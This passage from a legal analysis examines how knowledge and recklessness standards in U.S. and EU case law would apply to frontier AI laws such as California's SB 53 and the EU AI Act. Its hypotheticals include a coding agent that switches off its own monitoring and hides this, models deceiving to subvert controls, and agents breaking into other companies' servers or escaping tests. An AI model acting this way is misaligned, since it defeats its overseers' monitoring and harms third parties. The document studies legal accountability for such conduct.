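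Eli Lilly fared worse. Drug makers owe Medicaid a rebate that rises with the average price they receive for a drug. From 2005 to 2017, when Lilly raised a price, it charged wholesalers the difference on stock they already held. Lilly left these payments out of the average, which lowered its rebates by about $61 million. It treated them as part of the fees it paid wholesalers for distribution, which a manufacturer could exclude from the average if they were genuine service fees.

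In *United States ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly and Company* (2025), the Seventh Circuit upheld a jury's finding that Lilly had acted knowingly. The judges reasoned that if Lilly sold a drug for $10 on Monday and collected another dollar after a price rise on Wednesday, it had received $11. The evidence about Lilly's thinking was also unfavorable. Its contract with the government allowed "reasonable assumptions" where guidance was missing, but also required it to keep records of how it calculated prices. Lilly had no document justifying its exclusion of the later payments before 2011, and it wrote one only after the whistleblower, Ronald Streck, had sued other drug makers over the same practice.

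Lilly then described its reading in a letter to the Medicaid agency, which had told manufacturers that it would not review such letters and that they should not send them. When the agency audited drug makers in 2012, Lilly mentioned the exclusion once in 79 pages, in a footnote. Disclosing a reading therefore does not necessarily show that a company believed it, particularly if the company had reason to think nobody would review the disclosure.

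The disputed part of the ruling concerns how a jury may use a reading that the judges consider unreasonable. In its request for Supreme Court review, Eli Lilly (2026) objected that the Seventh Circuit had called its reading "highly probative circumstantial evidence of a culpable state of mind". It argued that this effectively restored an objective test, this time to the disadvantage of defendants. Much of the industry had used the same reading, the agency had never rejected it, and a trial judge and three appeals judges in another circuit had found it reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2026, which left a $193 million judgment in place but was not a ruling on the merits (Bloomberg Government, *High Court Rejects Eli Lilly’s Challenge to $193 Million Award*, 2026).

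The Lilly decision is partly right. A bad reading is some evidence that the defendant didn't believe it, because people rarely hold a view that nothing supports. But the inference should be weak when several judges have independently found the same view reasonable. The disagreement between the circuits also shows that an "objective" standard isn't necessarily predictable. In Safeco, a trial judge's agreement helped make the insurer's reading reasonable, and in Lilly, four judges agreed with the company.

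### Honest mistakes in criminal tax law

Criminal tax law protects people who are sincerely wrong more than either rule does. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cheek v. United States* (1991) was John Cheek, an airline pilot who stopped filing tax returns after 1979 and at one point claimed 60 withholding allowances. He had attended seminars run by a group that considered the federal income tax unconstitutional, and he said he sincerely believed that wages were not income, although judges in several civil cases had told him his arguments were frivolous. The trial judge instructed the jury that only a reasonable misunderstanding could excuse him. The jury convicted him, though at least two jurors wrote notes saying they thought he was sincere.

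The Court vacated the conviction. Willfulness in criminal tax law means intentionally violating a known duty, and a person who sincerely misunderstands the law doesn't know about the duty, however unreasonable the misunderstanding. The justices based this exception on the complexity of the tax code. They added that the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the more likely a jury is to conclude that the defendant simply disagreed with a duty he knew he had. The Seventh Circuit drew a similar inference about Lilly.

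The Court rejected Cheek's other argument, holding that a belief that the tax laws are unconstitutional is no defense, because someone who has reached that conclusion knows what the law requires. It noted that Cheek could have paid the tax and sued for a refund. A developer might similarly believe that a duty to publish its safety framework violates its right to free speech. If the same rule applied, its failure to publish would still be willful.

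### Legal mistakes in the EU

European law is much stricter. Schenker and 30 other freight companies agreed on prices in Austria through an association set up in 1994. Austria's cartel court had declared the association a "minor cartel" under Austrian law, and a specialist law firm had advised that it was not prohibited. When the authorities later sought fines under EU competition law, a court in Vienna found that the companies were not at fault.

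The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's top court, disagreed. According to its press release on the judgment, *Legal advice given by a law firm* (2013), a company that misjudges whether its conduct is lawful still owes the fine except in exceptional cases, such as when the competent authority gave it precise assurances. A lawyer's advice can never count as such an assurance. The Austrian court's decision couldn't either, because national authorities had no power to rule that conduct complied with EU law. Austria's highest court then refused even to treat the advice as a reason to lower the fine, according to Mondaq's *Austrian Supreme Court hands down final judgment following preliminary ruling by ECJ*.

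EU competition fines still require intention or negligence. *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (European Law Blog, 2013) explains that a company meets this condition if it must have realized that its conduct restricts competition, even if it did not think it was breaking the rules. Companies that agree on prices, for example, can hardly fail to realize that they are restricting competition.

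The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Kokott, had proposed a more lenient test. Kokott argued that the law should not encourage companies to get advice and then give that advice no weight. Under her test, a company could escape a fine if it relied in good faith on an independent specialist who knew all the facts and whose advice was not obviously wrong. But a company that went ahead when the law was unclear would still do so at its own risk, so developers facing ambiguous rules, who most need the excuse, would not get it.

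The Court applied similar reasoning to data protection in 2023, in a case about Deutsche Wohnen, a German landlord that had kept tenants' personal data for too long. Regulators can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation, but a violation qualifies if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the rules (SCL, *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR*). In June 2026 a Berlin court upheld the fine but cut it from €14.5 million to €900,000 because the company had cooperated and worked to fix its system (Lauwereys, 2026, *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*).

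The European Law Blog suggests that the test could be more lenient in hard cases, because it depends on what a company ought to have known. This matters for AI, where many duties are far less obvious than a ban on price fixing. For example, a provider may know that its model broke into another company's servers, but if nothing physical was damaged, it may not be obvious that this is a "serious incident". A provider that doesn't report the break-in is at fault if knowing the facts is enough, but it can argue that it isn't if fault also requires that it could have seen that silence was unlawful.

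### Three developers

Suppose three developers each have a coding agent that switches off its own monitoring and hides the fact. None of them reports it, and a court later decides that the law required a report. The first developer had studied the reporting duty beforehand and sincerely concluded that it didn't apply. The second thought it probably did apply, but kept quiet because a narrower reading, under which no report was required, was defensible. The third ignored the duty, and its lawyers came up with the narrower reading after the state sued.

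We assume that the narrow reading is wrong but reasonable, and that the law's penalty depends on one of the fault standards in these cases.

| Rule | Believer | Doubter | Latecomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable-reading defense (Safeco) | No penalty | No penalty | Disputed |
| Extra damages in patent law (Halo) | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
| Actual-belief test (SuperValu) | No penalty if the jury believes it | Penalty if the risk it saw was substantial and unjustifiable | Depends on what it believed before the suit |
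| Criminal tax rule (Cheek) | No conviction | Conviction only if it knew of the duty | Conviction only if it knew of the duty |
| EU competition rule (Schenker) | Fine | Fine | Fine |

The two main American rules differ most clearly when a developer doubts its own reading of the law. If that reading is objectively reasonable, the developer is protected under the footnote in Safeco but could be liable under SuperValu. It would probably escape liability under the criminal rule, which requires it to know that it has a duty, not just suspect it.

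The wording of Safeco supports arguments both for and against a company that adopts its reading of the law only after the fact. The footnote disregards the company's intent, but it refers to companies that "followed" a reading, and Safeco itself had held its view before anyone sued. Halo and SuperValu make it unlikely that courts will accept such a late reading. According to JD Supra's *SuperValu*, the rule from SuperValu is that a reasonable reading developed later cannot, on its own, defeat a finding of knowledge.

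The actual-belief test may not catch the latecomer, though. If the latecomer knew that the duty probably applied, it is in the doubter's position. But if nobody at the company considered the question, it was unaware of any risk and may be better off than a developer whose lawyers wrote a careful memo about their doubts. Whose beliefs count as the company's is a separate problem.

A company that sincerely believed an unreasonable reading cannot use the reasonable-reading defense and may pay a penalty for recklessness. Under SuperValu, it pays nothing if the jury accepts that it was sincere and unaware of a serious risk, unless courts decide that missing an obvious risk is enough. The actual-belief test is therefore more lenient than the reasonable-reading defense toward sincere companies with unreasonable readings, though it is harsher on companies that did not believe the reasonable reading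 they rely on.

### Fault standards in the invented example

The hypothetical developer from the discussion of Calfee and Craswell gains 10x − x²/2 from leaving risk x in place and causes others x²/2 in expected harm. Net social value, the gain minus the harm, is 10x − x², which reaches its maximum of 25 at x = 5. The legal limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6 under the clearer version of the rule, and anywhere between 0 and 10 under the vaguer one.

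So far, the developer has paid for all the harm whenever a court found x unlawful. Suppose instead that it pays only if it was also at fault, and that a court treats every possible limit within the band as a reasonable reading. Under the reasonable-reading defense, the developer then owes nothing unless x exceeds the top of the band.

Under the clearer rule, the developer goes to level 6, because any higher level would make it liable for all the harm. Net social value falls only from 25 to 24. Under the vaguer rule, it goes to level 10, beyond which it has nothing more to gain. It gains 50, other people suffer expected harm of 50, and the net social value is 0.

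That result depends on how readily courts accept a reading as reasonable. If they accept only readings with at least a one-in-four chance of being right, the developer stops at 5.5 under the clearer rule and 7.5 under the vaguer one. The net value under the vaguer rule is then about 18.8, still well below 25 but far above zero.

The result of the actual-belief test depends on how likely the developer must think a violation is before it is at fault. The law sets no number for a "substantial" risk. If the threshold is a believed violation risk of 50%, the developer stops at 5 under both rules, because the chance that the limit lies below 5 is 50% in both bands. It keeps all its gains up to that point and would owe half the harm, on average, just beyond it.

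With a trigger of 25%, the developer chooses differently under the two rules. Under the clearer rule it stops at 4.5 and keeps a gain of 34.9, because going further would leave it with less than 32.4. Under the vaguer rule it would have to stop at 2.5 to avoid fault, for a gain of only 21.9. It does better to accept liability and choose 5.49, as it did when liability did not require fault, for an expected payoff of 31.6.

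| Rule | Risk chosen, limit between 4 and 6 | Net social value | Risk chosen, limit between 0 and 10 | Net social value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault needed | 4.38 | 24.6 | 5.49 | 24.8 |
| Reasonable-reading defense | 6 | 24.0 | 10 | 0 |
| Actual belief, 50% trigger | 5 | 25.0 | 5 | 25.0 |
| Actual belief, 25% trigger | 4.5 | 24.8 | 5.49 | 24.8 |

In the vaguer case, the developer crosses any trigger set below about 39%. A very sensitive trigger therefore stops working as a threshold, because staying blameless costs more than the developer is willing to pay. Tripling the damages, as the False Claims Act does, brings the developer down from 5.49 to 3.73, but not back to 2.5.

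In this example, the choice of fault standard makes little difference when the rule is fairly clear. The loss is large only when the rule is very vague and the law allows the reasonable-reading defense. Frontier AI law may well meet both conditions now, although nobody can measure how wide the range of reasonable readings is.

The figures are too favorable to the actual-belief test because they are based on the assumption that the developer's beliefs match the true odds and that a court can discover those beliefs. Suppose the limit could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, but an optimistic developer sincerely believes that it lies between 5 and 10. With a trigger of 50%, the developer goes to 7.5, where the real chance of a violation is 75% and the net value is again about 18.8. The figures are also too favorable to the rule with no fault requirement, because they are based on the assumption that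 the developer can pay for all the harm and that courts find out about it.

### Who should bear the risk of an unclear law

The main argument for the reasonable-reading defense is fair notice, the principle that the state should not punish people for breaking a rule they could not have known. When it asked the Seventh Circuit to rehear Lilly's case, the Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that litigates on behalf of business, argued that the court was punishing reasonable conduct under uncertain regulations. The argument is strongest for new laws like SB 53. With no rulings to consult, even a developer with the best lawyers may not be able to learn which of two equally good readings a court will choose, so picking the wrong one is bad luck.

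The defense also gives companies a quicker answer, because a judge can often decide from the text and the guidance whether a reading is reasonable, without years of argument over emails and testimony. It doesn't put a company at a disadvantage for writing down its doubts.

A company that doubts its conduct is legal is a poor example of unfair surprise, however. It may not know what the law requires, but it knows it may be breaking the law, and the actual-belief test punishes it for ignoring that risk. The fair-notice argument is strongest for a company that sincerely believes its conduct is legal, and the actual-belief test already excuses that company unless a jury wrongly disbelieves it. That danger is real, because a company accused after a disaster may find it hard to persuade anyone that it was sincere.

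A developer that doubts whether a rule applies to it also has a stronger complaint about fair notice when following the broad reading would be expensive and irreversible. If it is unsure whether it must report an incident, it can file a report, which is lawful under either reading, and argue about the law later, much as Cheek could have paid his taxes and asked for a refund. But if it holds back a model because it is unsure whether it may release it, it cannot recover the lost months when a court decides that it was free to do so.

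Too many reports can also make each one less useful. In Safeco, the Court chose the narrower baseline partly because insurers would otherwise send notices to most new customers, who would ignore them like junk mail. A regulator with a small staff could likewise end up ignoring reports if every developer reported every odd episode to protect itself. The comparison is limited, though, because regulators can sort reports, while ordinary insurance customers have little reason to sort notices.

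The case for the actual-belief test is that it punishes people for choices they recognize as wrong. It also removes the incentive to have lawyers search for a narrow reading after the event, which under the broadest version of the defense would protect a company as well as having followed that reading all along. The main objection is that beliefs are hard to prove, and a company can cultivate convenient ones by hiring people inclined to see things its way and by not asking questions. Letting juries treat an unreasonable reading as evidence of bad faith partly answers this objection, but it does little when the reading is reasonable and the company never really believed it.

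The argument for the EU rule is that the company is usually best placed to find out what the law requires, and that excusing companies that relied on bad advice would create a market for it. Thirty-one freight companies had a law firm's opinion and still fixed prices. The rule's weakness is that it treats a company that checked carefully the same as one that didn't, except perhaps in the size of the fine, which gives companies less reason to check. Such a rule is easier to defend when companies can get a binding answer in advance. Schenker's exception for precise assurances helps a developer only if the authority is willing to give them.

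## What fault each AI law requires

American frontier AI laws are closer to Europe's treatment of cartels than to Safeco or SuperValu. California, New York and, since July 2026, Illinois have passed acts that let the state penalize a developer without proving that it knew it was breaking the law or was reckless about the risk. The EU requires intention or negligence, but its courts seldom accept a mistake about the law as an excuse.

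| Law | Fault the enforcer must prove | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Does a reasonable misreading excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | None stated | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Only for public statements made in good faith |
| RAISE Act (New York) | None stated | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as California |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | None stated | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as California |
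| AI Act, Article 101 (EU) | Intention or negligence | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Rarely |

### California's penalty clause

SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, penalizes a large developer for failing to publish a compliant document or send one to the state, making a misleading statement that the act prohibits, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can reach $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. The clause doesn't mention knowledge, recklessness or carelessness.

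The legislature excused honest mistakes in one place, the ban on misleading statements, which does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that privately doubted a defensible statement probably did not make it in good faith, although Safeco's footnote would protect it. The exception also does not cover a sincere but unreasonable statement, although a jury could clear the developer under SuperValu.

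Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any "high-risk" model. The developer sincerely and reasonably concludes that its new model isn't high-risk, releases it without the safeguards, and announces that it has followed its framework. If a court later decides the model was high-risk, the exception covers the announcement but not the release, so the developer could still owe up to $1 million for breaking its framework.

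Courts usually assume that lawmakers who write an excuse into one clause and leave it out of the next did so on purpose. Strict liability is therefore the most likely reading of the other three grounds, but developers have some arguments against it. A judge could treat an honest mistake as a less severe violation and set a small penalty. The reporting deadline is 15 days from "discovering" an incident, and a developer could argue that it discovers an incident only when it realizes that the event legally counts as one. The deadline would then never start to run for a company that sincerely reads the duty narrowly. A court should be wary of this argument, because it gives the most time to companies that never ask whether they have to report.

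The fault required to breach the framework duty depends partly on how the developer words its framework. If it promises to apply safeguards that it "reasonably believes are sufficient," it can hardly break that promise without being careless. If the promise refers only to the developer's own judgment, the developer may have to be insincere to break it.

Employees who report violations get more protection for their mistakes than developers do. A safety employee who discloses a suspected violation to the Attorney General needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that one occurred, so an employee who reasonably reads the law too broadly is still protected. The employee can also sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees.

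The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that misreads its reporting duty owes nothing under it. The clause also does not specify how to count violations. If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard and leaves it running for a month, the state might count one violation or thirty, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $30 million.

### How the penalties changed during drafting

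Earlier versions of SB 53 distinguished between honest and deliberate violations. One set a higher maximum penalty, with the amount left blank, for violations that were "willful or reckless". In July 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace this with tiers, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The tiers depended on whether the developer knew of the violation and whether it created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. They had been removed from the bill by September.

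| Violation | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no serious danger | $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | $1 million |
| Unknowing but dangerous, or knowing but not dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the cut from $10 million to $1 million among changes made to address opponents' concerns. But the cut helped only the worst repeat offenders. For a developer that misread the law without endangering anyone, the maximum penalty rose a hundredfold, and the developer could no longer fix a first mistake without a penalty. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork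 error. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the final act included no correction period.

The duty to report also became less clear over the same months. The July version would have required a developer to report any model that deceived it to subvert its controls outside a test. Lawmakers later added the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and dropped the lower penalty for honest mistakes about the duty. The July version would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, with auditors identifying any part of a company's safety protocol too unclear to show whether the company had complied. This would have directly addressed ambiguity in the rules companies write for themselves, but the legislature removed the audits.

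This history supports the strict reading of the penalty clause. The committee doesn't explain why the tiers disappeared, so a developer could argue that lawmakers meant courts to consider knowledge when judging severity. But the July tiers treated knowledge and danger as separate questions, and "severity" more naturally describes danger. Even if the argument succeeded, misreading the rules would reduce a developer's penalty but wouldn't excuse the violation.

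SB 53's penalties are also much lighter than those in SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat offenses. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

### New York and Illinois

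The New York State Senate's text of the state's amended act has the same four grounds and also specifies no mental state. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before the amendments, the maximums for breaking the transparency requirements were $10 million and $30 million.

The higher maximum for later violations could multiply the penalties for a single misreading. Suppose a developer applies the same narrow reading to five incidents and reports none of them. If each failure to report is a separate violation, the maximum total penalty is $13 million in New York and $5 million in California. New York's act doesn't specify whether a "subsequent" violation has to come after a judgment on the first. If it only has to come later, the penalties could add up before any court had rejected the developer's reading.

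The argument about discovery is weaker under New York's reporting deadline than under California's. Facts that support a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred are enough to start the 72 hours, so a company can't postpone the deadline by sincerely believing that nothing reportable happened. Having a reasonable narrow reading doesn't help the company much either, because if the broad reading was also reasonable and a court adopts it, the facts supported a reasonable belief from the start.

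*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses New York's penalty amounts and the same reasonable-belief trigger for its 72-hour deadline. Its framework duty begins on January 1, 2028, when large developers must also start hiring an independent auditor every year. Missing the audit is a fifth ground for a penalty.

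The auditor must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's transparency requirements and explain any material deviations. The developer must publish the report with redactions. These explanations may expose narrow readings of those requirements that would otherwise stay inside the company. The penalty clause makes no allowance for substantial compliance, so a company could pass its audit and still owe a penalty for a smaller breach.

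New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their acts, but California does not, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's act, SB 53, reserves only the civil penalty for the Attorney General. Plaintiffs might therefore try the state's unfair competition law, which lets people who have lost money sue over business practices that violate other statutes. They could win refunds and court orders but not damages, so this route would help paying customers more than disaster victims.

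### Fines under the EU AI Act

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, supplying misleading information, or refusing access to a model. These powers make it riskier for a provider to rely on a narrow reading of the rules and stay silent, because the Commission can ask what happened. In setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, along with any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. The EU's top court can cancel, lower or raise the fine.

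The Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance, so the first disputes are likely to concern newer models.

The Court of Justice would probably interpret "intentionally or negligently" as it does in competition and data protection law, so a lawyer's advice would rarely excuse a provider. But Article 101 of the AI Act does require fault, while SB 53 does not for most of its duties. A provider that follows the AI Act's literal wording on an open question can therefore argue that it was not at fault, which would not help it under most of SB 53. With so much more at stake under the AI Act, though, relying on that argument against the Commission's published guidelines would be rash.

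### Suits by victims

A developer could owe far more to the victims of a disaster than to any of the three states. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts all preserve existing rights and remedies, so people harmed by a model can still sue under tort law, the general law on compensation for injuries. The $1 million and $3 million maximums don't limit what they can recover.

The usual claim would be negligence, which requires the victim to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Obeying every safety statute isn't a complete defense, so a victim can win without showing that the developer broke one. SB 53's opening findings may help plaintiffs, because the legislature wrote there that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

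If the developer did break a statute, the victim's case becomes easier. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was careless if its violation caused an injury of the kind the statute aims to prevent, to someone the statute aims to protect. Failing to publish a document will rarely cause an injury, so breaking a publication duty will rarely trigger the presumption. Releasing a model without a safeguard that the developer's framework promised is more likely to trigger it, but the plaintiff would still have to persuade the court that breaking a company's own framework counts as breaking the statute. Even without the presumption, the framework could be evidence of what the company considered careful.

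The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to obey the law might have done. This is the closest California law comes to a general excuse for reasonable misreadings. A developer that studied an unclear duty and adopted a sensible reading has a good case for rebuttal, even if the court rejects that reading. In Illinois, too, violating a safety statute is evidence of negligence, which the defendant can answer by showing that it acted reasonably. A developer could therefore be penalized in the Attorney General's suit for a mistake that does not count as negligence in a victim's suit.

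A sensible interpretation of a reporting duty helps a developer only under the law that imposes the duty. A jury would still ask whether it was reasonable to release the model.

The difference is sharper for punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. In California the victim needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the conduct or approved it. Punitive damages therefore depend on what these people knew about the danger. If they release an AI agent knowing that it might attack a hospital's network, their sincere belief that its deceptions fall below the reporting threshold would be no defense to punitive damages.

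### Selling to the government

A developer that sells models to the federal government can also be liable under the False Claims Act, the statute at issue in SuperValu. The developer must have asked the government for money, so breaking a state AI law isn't enough by itself. The most likely case is a contract where the developer promises to follow its safety framework or to comply with the law in general. If it then bills the agency while knowingly breaking that promise, the bill may be false even if every figure on it is correct.

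The Supreme Court accepted a version of this theory in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), with limits. The bill must contain specific representations about the product that are misleading because the company did not disclose the breach. The breach must also be important enough to affect the government's decision to pay. If the agency knew about the breach and kept paying, that is strong evidence that the breach was not important enough.

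Because the actual-belief test applies here, a sincere misreading of the framework can excuse the developer. Without that excuse, it may owe triple damages. If a court found that the breach had made a $20 million contract worthless to the agency, the damages would be $60 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, but whistleblowers can bring these suits themselves and keep a share of the money. The federal contract may also replace the state duty, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms.

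### Proposals that would change the standard

A second Illinois bill, Senate Bill 3444, would have protected developers from victims' suits. Its name, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, is very close to that of the act the governor signed. News coverage described the bill as limiting liability to harm that a developer caused intentionally or recklessly. The bill does so only for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, and only if the developer published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report.

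Under this bill, a careless misreading that led to a disaster would usually not make the developer liable. The bill doesn't define "recklessly", so a developer could argue for Safeco's definition and claim that any reasonable reading of its safety duties was protected. The requirement to follow the protocol is stricter. A developer that broke its protocol through an honest misreading would lose the liability shield, though victims would still have to prove negligence. The bill mentions following the protocol only before release, so a company that later abandoned its promised monitoring could apparently keep the shield.

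OpenAI backed the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), which draws on coverage in Wired. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said the bill had a slim chance of passing and that 90% of Illinois residents polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Such a question probably favors that answer, since few people would choose an "exemption" without hearing the conditions. Wisor's forecast has held up so far. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page, and the governor signed the audit law six weeks later.

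The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for state legislatures. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent". Catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or $1 billion in property damage, with losses added up over twelve months. Victims could sue, and a state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no maximum if the harm disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill would also void contracts that shift the cost to a developer's customers.

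Under the model bill, a developer's mistaken reading of a safety rule would be no excuse and would hardly matter, because liability depends on the harm and not on compliance with a rule. In Calfee and Craswell's terms, the developer would bear all of L(x) at every level of risk, so it would have no reason to look for a narrow reading of its safety duties. This is the bill's main advantage when there is no agreement on what safety requires. The bill works less well when a disaster costs more than the developer owns, and it does nothing about warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt.

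The draft has its own ambiguities. Companies that publish their model weights would be liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" harm, which brings back a question much like the one in negligence. That clause also covers "high-capability" models, a term the bill never defines, although it does define "frontier" models.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would have fewer new duties to misread. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a developer would learn how the regulator interprets the release conditions before releasing the model.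 The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, even if the developers meant no harm.

Another proposal would extend computer-crime law to reckless developers. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so it is a poor fit for a developer whose agent breaks into another company's servers without instructions to do so. Under a recklessness standard, prosecutors would ask whether the developer ignored a serious risk of such a break-in. Misreading a reporting duty would not be a defense, because a company can know that its model might attack someone while sincerely believing that no safety statute covers that risk.

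## How a company comes to know, and what it avoids learning

To apply a recklessness standard to an AI developer, prosecutors would have to prove what the company was aware of. The False Claims Act and California's rule on punitive damages already require proof of this kind. A company has no mind of its own, so courts have to decide whose knowledge counts. That choice matters most when the law is unclear, because people in the same company often disagree about what it requires.

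### Liability for what employees do

Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. The doctrine developed in injury law, where a company can owe damages even if the employee acted recklessly or against express orders. The Supreme Court brought it into federal criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909), which upheld the conviction of a railroad whose managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The employee must also have meant, at least in part, to benefit the company.

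Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls the decision a serious mistake because punishing one party for another's crime conflicts with the ethics behind criminal law. But he concedes that federal courts have consistently upheld it.

Some rules attribute only senior officials' state of mind to the company. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) calls this senior-officer attribution, and California uses it for punitive damages. If one engineer conceals a dangerous incident to protect a product launch, the company can be guilty of a federal crime, but it owes no punitive damages in California if nobody senior was involved.

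The law treats an AI agent as property rather than as an employee, as Mukherjee and Chang explain, so it has no state of mind that a court could attribute to its developer. Prosecutors would look at the people who built or launched it. Ballard Spahr (2026) points to *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court upheld a computer-crime conviction even though the defendant's self-replicating program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The comparison is limited because Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, while a developer whose agent escapes from a test usually meant to keep it contained. When Ballard Spahr wrote in August 2026, no court had decided whether the computer-crime statute applies to frontier models.

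### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, one person may know the facts while another knows the law. Federal courts have disagreed about whether to treat the company as knowing both.

The leading case for combining what individual employees know is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, handed a single teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports. It argued that the rule did not clearly cover several smaller checks cashed together, but the court disagreed because the regulation defined a transaction by the physical transfer of cash.

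The crime required willfulness, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew of its duty. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The judge applied this doctrine, called collective knowledge, to knowledge of the law as well as of the facts.

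The bank objected that the instruction would let a jury convict it for poor internal communication. The First Circuit replied that companies divide their work into small components, which made the instruction "not only proper but necessary". Without it, a company could avoid conviction by keeping its departments from sharing what they know.

Conviction required both knowledge and an intent to disobey the law. The jury could find the bank's intent in a single employee or in "flagrant organizational indifference", judged by how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. A former teller testified that the head teller had once skipped a report because McDonough was "a good customer". An internal memo had told branch managers to report several transactions that together passed $10,000 in a day. The jury acquitted McDonough and both head tellers but convicted the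 bank.

The First Circuit also let the jury consider what the bank did afterwards. On August 7, 1984, law enforcement officers told the bank that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank was still within the fifteen-day deadline for reporting his July 31 withdrawal, but it reported nothing until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. SB 53 also has a fifteen-day reporting deadline. If a developer learned that its narrow reading was probably wrong and still left a recent incident unreported, prosecutors who had to prove fault could use its silence as evidence of what it had thought all along.

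The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to apply collective knowledge under the False Claims Act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) to advise it on the release and recycling of slightly radioactive material. SAIC promised it had no conflicts of interest but was also working with companies that stood to profit from such recycling. A jury had awarded almost $2 million, and the trial judge had tripled that and added $577,500 in penalties.

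The judge had told the jurors to combine all employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit objected that this let them find fraud even if nobody at SAIC knew about both the contract and the outside work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. Congress wrote the Act to punish fraud and gross carelessness, not honest mistakes. The court threw out the fraud verdict but upheld the finding of breach of contract, which doesn't require guilty knowledge.

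The D.C. Circuit distinguished the bank's case by saying that the conviction there had depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. That is only partly right, since the jury could also convict for organizational indifference. The court's better distinction is that the False Claims Act already covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so if a company's structure kept it from learning the truth, the government can offer that structure as evidence of either. The government still has to persuade a jury that the company was avoiding the truth or was grossly careless, which the collective-knowledge instruction would have made unnecessary.

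This also suggests how a court might treat information that no human has read. Suppose a developer's automated monitor flags an agent's deception and nobody opens the alert for a month. No employee knows about the deception, so there is no employee knowledge to combine. But a company that built the monitor and assigned nobody to read its alerts would have trouble denying reckless disregard.

### Willful blindness

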